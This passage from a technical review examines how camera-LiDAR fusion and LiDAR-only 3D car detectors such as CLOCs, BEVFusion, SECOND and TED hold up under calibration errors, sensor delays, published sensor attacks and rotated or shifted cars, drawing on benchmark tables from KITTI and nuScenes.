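The only test of CLOCs among these studies is by Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*. Their version combines SECOND with Cascade R-CNN and scores 79.70 per cent AP on moderate KITTI cars at an IoU of 0.7. They rotated the LiDAR relative to the camera about one axis at a time and reported the share of AP that remained. Converted back into AP, the results for CLOCs are:

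| Rotation | About X | About Y | About Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 76.5 | 32.7 | 76.5 |
| 1 degree | 66.2 | 3.2 | 66.2 |
| 2 degrees | 45.4 | 4.8 | 44.6 |

Late fusion gave CLOCs little protection. CLOCs kept an average of 58 per cent of its AP across the nine settings. EPNet, which adds image features to individual LiDAR points, and Frustum ConvNet, which uses image detections to select the points it examines, each kept 54 per cent.

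The mismatch in the image doesn't easily explain such a severe collapse about the Y axis. CLOCs can't move SECOND's boxes, and at one degree of rotation the boxes for most nearby cars should still overlap well with their matches in the image. When Pang and colleagues removed this overlap from CLOCs' inputs and retrained it, AP fell by less than 4 points.

The scoring may explain this. KITTI's labels give positions in the camera's coordinates, so boxes found in the LiDAR's coordinates have to be converted before they are scored. If this conversion also used the disturbed calibration, even a perfect detector's boxes would land in the wrong place. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the box for a car 1.6 m wide fails once it is 0.28 m off to the side. A yaw error of 0.5 degrees shifts it that far at 32 m, one degree at 16 m and 2 degrees at 8 m. This would fit the steep fall in the table. It would also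 fit the results at one degree, where three detectors with very different kinds of fusion all dropped to between 4 and 9 per cent of their original AP.

Running SECOND alone under the same rotations would show whether the camera caused the collapse in AP, but Gao and colleagues tested no LiDAR-only detector. If SECOND's AP also collapsed, the camera would not be the cause. The results for the three axes are also puzzling, because yaw and pitch errors should both do serious damage and roll errors should do little, yet two of the axes gave almost identical, fairly mild results. The table is therefore good evidence that a wrong calibration can ruin the system's output, but weak evidence about how much of the harm comes from fusion.

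### Do other fusion detectors lose their advantage?

Dong and colleagues added random noise to the calibration matrices of five fusion detectors. The noise in the rotation matrix ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, which would be roughly 1 to 6 degrees for a pure rotation about one axis. The shifts were negligible. The table gives AP for moderate cars on KITTI and mean AP over ten categories on nuScenes, averaged over five severities.

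| Detector | Dataset | Aligned | Calibration disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | KITTI | 82.72 | 35.14 |
| FocalsConv | KITTI | 85.88 | 43.01 |
| FUTR3D | nuScenes | 64.17 | 63.77 |
| TransFusion | nuScenes | 66.38 | 66.22 |
| BEVFusion | nuScenes | 68.45 | 68.39 |

LiDAR-only detectors don't use this calibration to find objects, so their ordinary scores are a reasonable baseline, although Dong and colleagues did not run them in this test. On KITTI, with undisturbed calibration, FocalsConv scores 4.3 points higher than SECOND (81.59) and 1.5 higher than PV-RCNN (84.39). With the disturbed calibration, it scores about 39 points lower than SECOND. On nuScenes, all three fusion detectors still score higher than CenterPoint (59.28), the best LiDAR-only detector there, when the calibration is disturbed.

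Part of this contrast probably comes from the detectors' designs, since the two that failed both look up image features for individual points or voxels. The scoring also differs, because nuScenes accepts boxes whose centres are up to several metres off. But the losses on nuScenes are suspiciously small, since BEVFusion lost 0.06 points under errors that should move image features by several map cells at 50 m.

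Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, found much larger losses on the same dataset. They took one version of BEVFusion, whose LiDAR branch is partly built from SECOND, and swapped in different ways of combining the two sets of features. They then added random errors up to a fixed limit, in all three directions or about all three axes at once. The mean AP of five of their eight variants was:

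| How the features combine | Aligned | Up to 10 cm | Up to 100 cm | Up to 1 degree | Up to 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, as in MVX-Net | 55.33 | 55.27 | 49.52 | 53.47 | 46.73 |
| Concatenation | 47.30 | 47.29 | 41.69 | 46.53 | 37.43 |
| BEVFusion's own method | 57.20 | 56.23 | 49.18 | 54.51 | 46.40 |
| New method | 55.75 | 55.08 | 49.55 | 53.53 | 44.13 |
| New method, trained with noise | 56.34 | 57.14 | 53.92 | 55.89 | 49.36 |

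In one study, BEVFusion lost almost 11 points with calibration errors of up to 3 degrees, while Dong and colleagues measured almost no loss with mostly larger errors. The two studies used different versions of BEVFusion, but this hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Fusion software often stores the calibration in several matrices, and a test that changes a matrix the detector barely uses would show little loss. Checking which matrices each test changed would show whether this happened.

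The results by Kårefjärds and colleagues are more useful for deciding whether to keep the camera, because they include a LiDAR-only detector, PointPillars, which scored 39.71. With misalignment of up to 3 degrees, six of the eight fusion variants still beat it by 2 to 10 points. The exceptions were concatenation and a method from another version of BEVFusion, which scored 37.74. The nuScenes scanner has only 32 beams, so a camera can add more there than on KITTI, and the benchmark's lenient matching by centre distance hides small displacements.

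The best robustness result that Kårefjärds and colleagues report seems to come from training with noise, although they credit their new method. Without noise in training, the new method did worse than BEVFusion's own at rotations of 1 and 3 degrees. Adding a little noise in the last of six training epochs raised the new method's score at 3 degrees by 5 points and did not reduce its accuracy on aligned data. They did not train BEVFusion's own method with noise, so it might have improved just as much.

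### When one sensor is late

Bad timing can produce the same mismatch as bad calibration. If the camera image is 0.1 seconds older than the LiDAR sweep and the vehicle is turning at 30 degrees a second, the two views differ by 3 degrees. On a straight road, the mismatch is much smaller for a car ahead at the same speed, but a car crossing at 10 m/s moves a metre between the two readings.

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed each sensor separately. When the LiDAR was one frame late, MVX-Net's AP for cars on KITTI fell from 84.1 to 9.7, and BEVFusion's on nuScenes fell from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying the camera had almost no effect on MVX-Net and lowered BEVFusion's AP for cars by 7.4 per cent.

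These results reflect old data more than disagreement between the sensors. At 50 km/h a vehicle travels 1.4 m in one KITTI frame, so boxes from the previous sweep put a parked car 1.4 m too far ahead. A LiDAR-only detector would make the same error, though Shahriar and colleagues did not test one. When they delayed both of BEVFusion's sensors by one frame, which removes the disagreement, AP for cars fell even further, to 9.6. An up-to-date camera therefore made up for some of the damage from a late LiDAR, even though the two sensors disagreed.

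Dong and colleagues also found that timing errors did far more harm than calibration errors on nuScenes. With one sensor's data stuck for 2 to 10 frames, FUTR3D scored 51.43, BEVFusion 49.02 and TransFusion 43.65, all below CenterPoint's normal score of 59.28. The comparison favours CenterPoint, whose score would also fall if its LiDAR data were old. Gao and colleagues found the same in DFMOT, a tracker that, like their version of CLOCs, combines SECOND with Cascade R-CNN. Delaying the LiDAR data by 0.3 seconds cut its tracking score by nearly 60 per cent, while delaying the camera data by the same amount cut it by 10 to 20 per cent.

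### Does agreement between sensors stop an attacker?

A single object can deceive both sensors in a fusion system, which weakens the common argument that fusion is safer because an attacker would have to deceive two sensors. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) optimised the shape of an object placed in the road so that it misled the camera and LiDAR branches together.

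Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked only the LiDAR. They found that earlier attacks with false LiDAR points failed against fusion, which supports the argument for a second sensor. But false points placed along the camera's line of sight to a real object deceived every fusion detector they tested. CLOCs would probably also match the false LiDAR detection with the camera's detection of the real object, because the two line up in the image and its overlap test uses only the image.

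### Can a vehicle notice the error and correct it?

Detecting that a calibration is wrong is easier than finding the correct one. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained a network to judge whether the calibration is wrong by comparing the image with the projected LiDAR points. On 4,541 KITTI frames with simulated errors, it detected 98 per cent of rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree and 98 per cent of shifts between 4 and 10 cm, with no false alarms. It takes 26.5 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor, fast enough to check every sweep.

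With an error of 0.5 degrees, CLOCs still has an image IoU of 0.61 for a car at 50 m, so this check could detect the error before most matches are lost. However, Tahiraj and colleagues trained and tested on data from the same recording vehicle, and they did not test rotations between 0.1 and 0.5 degrees. The network also missed up to 12 per cent of the errors when they altered the camera's internal settings, such as its focal length.

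Shahriar and colleagues built a similar check for late data. It compares camera and LiDAR features over three consecutive messages. When the delay was constant, the check rated a delayed example as more suspicious than a normal one 97 per cent of the time on KITTI and 99 per cent on nuScenes. When the delay was random, it did so 92 per cent of the time on KITTI and 88 per cent on nuScenes.

Automatic correction is riskier. *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (Ma and Yan, 2026) tested a common method that aligns depth edges in the LiDAR data with edges in the image. On driving data from Argoverse 2, the method increased the average rotation error from 1.25 to 6.24 degrees and added 25 cm of position error. Leaves, shadows and road markings create many image edges where depth doesn't change, and in 93 per cent of the cases examined, the method found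 a wrong position that matched better than its starting point. Using 20 frames together reduced large rotation errors by 2.5 degrees but increased position error by 18 cm.

Learned methods may do better. *RC-AutoCalib* (2025) describes a network that corrected random calibration errors between a camera and a radar. After the correction, a detector's mean AP was only 0.27 per cent lower than with the true calibration. The network can also align a camera with a LiDAR, but the published detection test covers only radar. Narayanan and colleagues build the correction into the detector, which estimates the offset between the camera and LiDAR maps and gives less weight to whichever sensor seems unreliable.

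Because CLOCs leaves SECOND unchanged, a vehicle that detects a bad calibration has the simpler option of ignoring the camera and using SECOND's own scores. Gao and colleagues tried something similar by passing confident LiDAR detections straight to the output. When the camera failed completely, this restored CLOCs from zero to about 94 per cent of its normal AP, but they did not try it with a misaligned camera. Falling back on SECOND is also safe only if the camera is the sensor that moved. A check that compares the two sensors doesn't show which one moved, and if it was the LiDAR, SECOND will give high scores to boxes in the wrong place.

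## What makes a detector less sensitive to rotation and position?

Designers can train a detector on rotated and shifted data, build the network to account for rotation, or combine detections from several sweeps. The best-documented gains are in ordinary accuracy. The main tests of TED, EON and RIDE, three designs made for rotation, use normal driving data, a few preset rotations or random rotations, not the small rotation that harms detection most.

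### Random rotations and shifts in training

Augmentation randomly changes the training data so the network learns from more varied examples, and it adds no computation when the detector runs. Yan and colleagues turned each object by up to 90 degrees and each scene by up to 45, and shifted every object by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.0, presumably in metres. They also rescaled scenes by up to 5 per cent and pasted in cars from other training sweeps, but did not shift whole scenes.

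Later training methods use smaller shifts. *WCNN3D* describes a detector trained with shifts whose standard deviation along each axis is 0.25 for objects and 0.2 for scenes. *Equivariant Spatio-Temporal Self-Supervision for LiDAR Object Detection* (Hegde, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) gives 0 to 0.2 m as the standard range for scenes. If the 0.25 is in metres, an object moves more than a metre along a given axis only about once in 16,000 draws, so robustness to larger shifts has to come from the variety of distances in the recorded data.

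SECOND's training goes through the data 160 times, so each car appears at about 160 random angles, little more than a degree apart on average. Training covers combinations of angle and position much less densely. In steps of 1 degree and 10 cm, a range of 180 degrees and an area of 4 m by 4 m contain 180 × 40 × 40 = 288,000 poses, although similar cars appear in some of the poses that any one car misses.

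Even dense coverage of the allowed poses does not limit the worst-case loss, because training minimises the average loss. If the loss is never negative and averages L over all allowed poses, the share of poses with a loss of at least t is at most L/t. For example, if L is 0.05 and a missed car has a loss of 1, the detector can miss the car in at most 5 per cent of poses. Those poses could still form a band 3 degrees wide in a 60-degree range. The bound also applies only to the training scenes.

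SECOND's published matching rule may keep many rotated cars from serving as positive training examples, because about 44 per cent of cars turned by a random angle match neither anchor. OpenPCDet's matching rule avoids this without extra computation.

Hegde and colleagues also use rotations before the labelled training. They rotate each unlabelled point cloud by one of ten angles and train SECOND's 3D layers to produce features from which a classifier can predict the angle, so the features must retain information about rotation. For shifts, they train the layers to give matching features to the same point in two shifted copies of a cloud. After normal training on all of KITTI's labels, SECOND's mean AP over three classes was 69.81 per cent, against 66.69 without this pretraining. For cars at moderate difficulty, the gain was only 0.6 points. The pretraining does not change the detector's speed.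 These scores are for ordinary KITTI data, so they do not measure how the detector responds to a turned car.

### Running the network on several rotated copies

Test-time augmentation needs no retraining. It runs the detector on several rotated or mirrored copies of a sweep, reverses the transformation on the predicted boxes and merges them. When Wu and colleagues tried this with Voxel-RCNN, a two-stage voxel detector, AP for moderate-difficulty cars on KITTI rose from 85.72 to 86.65 per cent. However, the time per sweep rose from 0.04 to 0.27 seconds, which is too slow for a scanner that turns ten times a second.

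Their own detector, TED, reduces this cost by combining the copies inside the network:

1. It makes six copies of the cloud, from three rotations with and without a mirror reflection, and runs the same sparse convolutions on each.
2. It turns the six bird's-eye-view maps back to the original orientation and keeps the largest value of each feature in each cell. An ordinary 2D network proposes boxes from the combined map.
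3. For each proposed box, it collects features from the matching place in all six copies and uses them to refine the box.

Suppose the three rotations are evenly spaced, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If the scene turns by 120 degrees, the copies swap places, and the combined map turns with the scene apart from small interpolation errors. After a 10-degree turn, however, all six copies differ from the original six. The 2D network that proposes the boxes is not equivariant to rotation either. TED's structure therefore does not guarantee exact equivariance for the small turns that matter most in traffic, although it may still help with them.

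More rotations improve accuracy up to a point, as the results for the LiDAR-only version show:

| Rotations | AP, moderate KITTI cars | Sweeps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.73 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 87.13 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 87.91 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 87.95 | 9.3 |

With three rotations, TED processes scans barely as fast as the scanner produces them, and it needs about twice as much graphics memory as Voxel-RCNN. It scores 2.62 points higher than Voxel-RCNN, of which 0.43 comes from the augmentation that imitates distant cars.

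Wu and colleagues also applied six fixed combinations of rotation and reflection to the input, and TED's accuracy varied less than Voxel-RCNN's. This is direct evidence that TED is more robust, but six settings can easily miss the angle at which accuracy drops most. The test also rotated the whole scene, whereas a car changing lanes rotates relative to the road.

### Turning one object in a still scene

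EON, the design in *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection*, deals with this second case. Its early layers process the surroundings of each point in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. A small classifier then estimates which way the object at that point faces, and the network keeps only the features for that orientation. Later layers, which combine information over a larger area, therefore work with the object's shape and not its heading. The network predicts a box relative to the object, then rotates it back into the scene's coordinates.

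Indoor scans provide the best evidence for treating objects separately. On the ScanNetV2 dataset, the VoteNet detector had a mean AP of 28.3 per cent at an IoU of 0.5, and EON raised it to 36.5. When the network stayed equivariant to rotations of the whole scene throughout, the score was 26.9, slightly worse than with no equivariance. *Efficient Continuous Group Convolutions for Local SE(3) Equivariance in 3D Point Clouds* (2025) also reports that designs for whole-scene rotation fail when parts of a scene rotate separately.

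On KITTI, adding EON to PointRCNN raised AP for moderate-difficulty pedestrians from 55.93 to 61.08 per cent, but for cars only from 78.29 to 78.61. The paper attributes this difference to pedestrians facing in all directions while most cars are aligned with the road. If so, the car result is weak evidence about how well EON handles turned cars, since the test data contain few of them.

EON also depends on its own estimate of the heading. A tiny turn can switch a car near the border between two of the four orientations from one to the other, and the ordinary layers still have to handle the remaining angle within each orientation. On ScanNetV2, at an IoU of 0.25, VoteNet with EON scored 56.7 per cent. It scored 69.8 per cent when the researchers supplied the true orientations and marked which points belonged to objects. EON is also slow. Wu and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per sweep, more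 than four times as long as TED.

### Features that rotation leaves unchanged

*RIDE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids a fixed list of angles. For each point, it computes five horizontal distances and three angles between the point, one neighbour, the centre of a small neighbourhood and the average position of the points in that neighbourhood. These eight numbers stay the same when the recorded points turn about the vertical axis or shift horizontally, though Wang and colleagues tested only rotations. A ninth number, the point's height, would change if the scanner tilted.

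Features that stay the same when a car turns can't show which way it faces. RIDE therefore also keeps the detector's ordinary features and uses them to predict the yaw, so the complete detector is still sensitive to rotation.

Wang and colleagues trained detectors with the usual scene rotations of up to 45 degrees. They then tested them on KITTI scenes rotated by random angles, first up to 45 degrees and then up to 180. The table gives average precision (AP) for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level.

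| Detector | Within 45° | Any angle | Sweeps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSSD | 80.3 | 58.5 | 63.1 |
| 3DSSD with RIDE | 82.4 | 63.2 | 43.7 |
| IA-SSD | 80.3 | 62.2 | 70.2 |
| IA-SSD with RIDE | 81.6 | 68.2 | 62.7 |
| PointRCNN | 80.3 | 67.5 | 25.4 |
| PointRCNN with RIDE | 80.0 | 70.6 | 22.9 |

RIDE helps all three detectors at arbitrary angles, but most of the loss remains. It narrows the gap between the two tests by 12 per cent for 3DSSD and by about a quarter for the others.

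The headline 53 per cent improvement in rotation robustness for IA-SSD overstates the gain. Wang and colleagues measure robustness by the gap between a detector's scores within 45 degrees and at arbitrary angles, which also shrinks if the detector gets worse within 45 degrees. For moderate pedestrians, IA-SSD's gap fell from 8.2 points to 0.1, but more than half of that came from a drop in the score within 45 degrees, from 52.4 to 48.0. With PointRCNN, RIDE even lowered the arbitrary-angle score for moderate cyclists, from 67.9 to 61.5.

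The test also reveals little about small turns, because the angles are random and five in six of those in the wider test exceed 30 degrees. KITTI labels only objects in the camera's view, so rotating a scene by 180 degrees puts every labelled car behind the scanner, where there were none in training. This unfamiliar position probably explains much of the drop in performance. On nuScenes, which has labels all around the vehicle, 3DSSD's AP for cars fell only from 74.1 to 71.6, although that dataset's more lenient matching may also have helped. These results don't measure the different problem of a car that turns 20 degrees in its lane.

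### Equivariant networks since 2025

*Eyes All Around* (Darshan, Rajesh and Kumari, June 2026) applied TED's approach to a LiDAR that covers all directions. It divided each sweep into three 120-degree sectors, extended each by 15 degrees on both sides, and trained with random rotations of up to about 120 degrees. The extensions are meant to keep any object from being cut in two. But a car seen from the side at less than about 8 m spans more than 30 degrees, so neither sector would contain all of it if it were centered on a border.

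Darshan and colleagues used 5,200 sweeps of Indian city traffic. They can't release the data, and contracts also limited comparisons with other detectors, so it is hard to tell how much the equivariant layers contributed. They left running speed out of the study.

*Learning Coordinate-based Convolutional Kernels for Continuous SE(3) Equivariant and Efficient Point Cloud* (2026) replaces the fixed list of angles with a convolution that is equivariant to all 3D rotations and shifts. It argues that a finite set of angles is a poor match for continuous rotation. In principle, a vehicle detector using this convolution could handle a 10-degree turn as exactly as a 90-degree one.

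Exact equivariance would not solve the whole problem, because it covers only a rotation of the recorded points. When a car turns, the LiDAR scans it again and records different points.

### Rotating the input as a defence

A vehicle could also rotate every point cloud before detection and rotate the boxes back afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 22.5-degree clockwise rotation against the attack that moves individual points by up to 10 cm. The table shows how much of its original mean AP each detector kept on KITTI.

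| Detector | No defence | Attacker unaware of the rotation | Attacker expects the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.28% | 59.52% | 7.66% |
| SECOND | 70.80% | 75.47% | 70.56% |
| 3DSSD | 19.07% | 31.56% | 19.44% |
| PointRCNN | 14.44% | 25.44% | 16.83% |

The rotation disrupts an attack designed for the original cloud, for instance by moving points into different pillars. But an attacker who knows the angle can design the attack for the rotated cloud, which removes almost all of the protection. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat the second result as the relevant one, because a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

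If a car is turned, rotating the input by a fixed angle would only change which yaws the detector handles badly. For example, if an attacker can choose a yaw from −30 to 30 degrees, a fixed rotation of −22.5 degrees would give the detector yaws from −52.5 to 7.5 degrees. SECOND could do worse on this range, since it includes −45 degrees, the angle furthest from both anchors. Using several rotations and merging the results makes more sense, as in test-time augmentation or the smoothed detectors that COMMIT certifies, but it multiplies the computation.

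### Training on the worst poses

Adversarial training replaces random examples with the most harmful ones. For poses, the difference from augmentation is a single step. If ℓ(w, x, z) is the loss of a network with weights w on scene x in pose z, then

augmentation: minimise over w the average over x of the average over z of ℓ(w, x, z)

adversarial training: minimise over w the average over x of the maximum over z of ℓ(w, x, z).

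In practice, one would try several poses of each car at every training step and learn from the one with the highest loss. Yan and colleagues needed 19 hours to train SECOND on one graphics card. If checking a pose takes a third as long as a full training step, trying ten poses per step would take about 82 hours. That is practical, and the finished detector would run as fast as before. But ten poses can still miss a narrow range of angles at which the detector does poorly. Edited recordings would also train the network on cars that no scanner could have recorded, and avoiding this would require a simulator to rescan every pose.

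The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained detectors against attacks that move, remove or add points. Training against moved points raised PointPillars' mean AP under that attack from 4.90 to 47.16 per cent, but lowered its mean AP on normal data from 67.22 to 64.69 per cent. SECOND scored slightly higher on normal data when trained with a method that balances the losses on normal and attacked data (70.35 per cent) than with ordinary training (69.64 per cent).

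Some of the other results are suspiciously good. After standard adversarial training, SECOND scored 84.99 per cent on attacked point clouds but only 65.62 per cent on normal ones, and an attack should not make cars easier to find. Zhang and colleagues trained with a one-step attack computed from the true boxes. Networks trained this way can learn to infer the boxes from the pattern that the attack leaves in the data, which would explain the scores.

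None of these attacks rotates or shifts a whole car, so the experiments do not test adversarial training against worst-case rigid movement. But adversarial training is well suited to poses, because a car's poses are much easier to search than the positions of separate points.

### Tracking over successive sweeps

A tracker links detections over time. It predicts where each known car should be in the next sweep, and can keep tracking a car for a while if the detector misses it. This adds little computation and requires no change to the detector.

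How long a tracker can safely fill a gap in detections depends on how the car moves during it. If the tracker assumes constant speed and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the predicted position is off by 0.16 m after two missed sweeps, 1 m after five and 4 m after ten.

A tracker can also use weak detections. A vehicle might require a confidence of 0.8 for a new car but accept 0.5 where the tracker already predicts one. In Huang and colleagues' simulated test of SECOND, this rule would keep a known car at every angle up to 20 degrees in all 62 scenarios, but at every angle up to 30 degrees in only 2.

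Misses caused by a car's pose are harder for a tracker to fill in than random misses. If a detector missed a car in 10 per cent of sweeps, independently, it would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 runs of five sweeps. But a car stopped at a bad angle is still at that angle in the next sweep, so the detector may miss it again. If the detector has never found the car, the tracker also has no track to continue. The ego vehicle's movement may help, since at 50 km/h it closes the distance from 15 to 10 m in less than four sweeps, but by then it is already close to the car.

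Tracking helps less with boxes that are confident but wrong. Averaging over time reduces random errors but not a constant offset, which may be the cause of FocalsConv's failures. A changing error can look like movement, as when Lou and colleagues used cardboard to make a parked car appear to drive off.

Huang and colleagues judged each simulated scan separately, so their worst-case results do not show how many of the failures a tracker would bridge.
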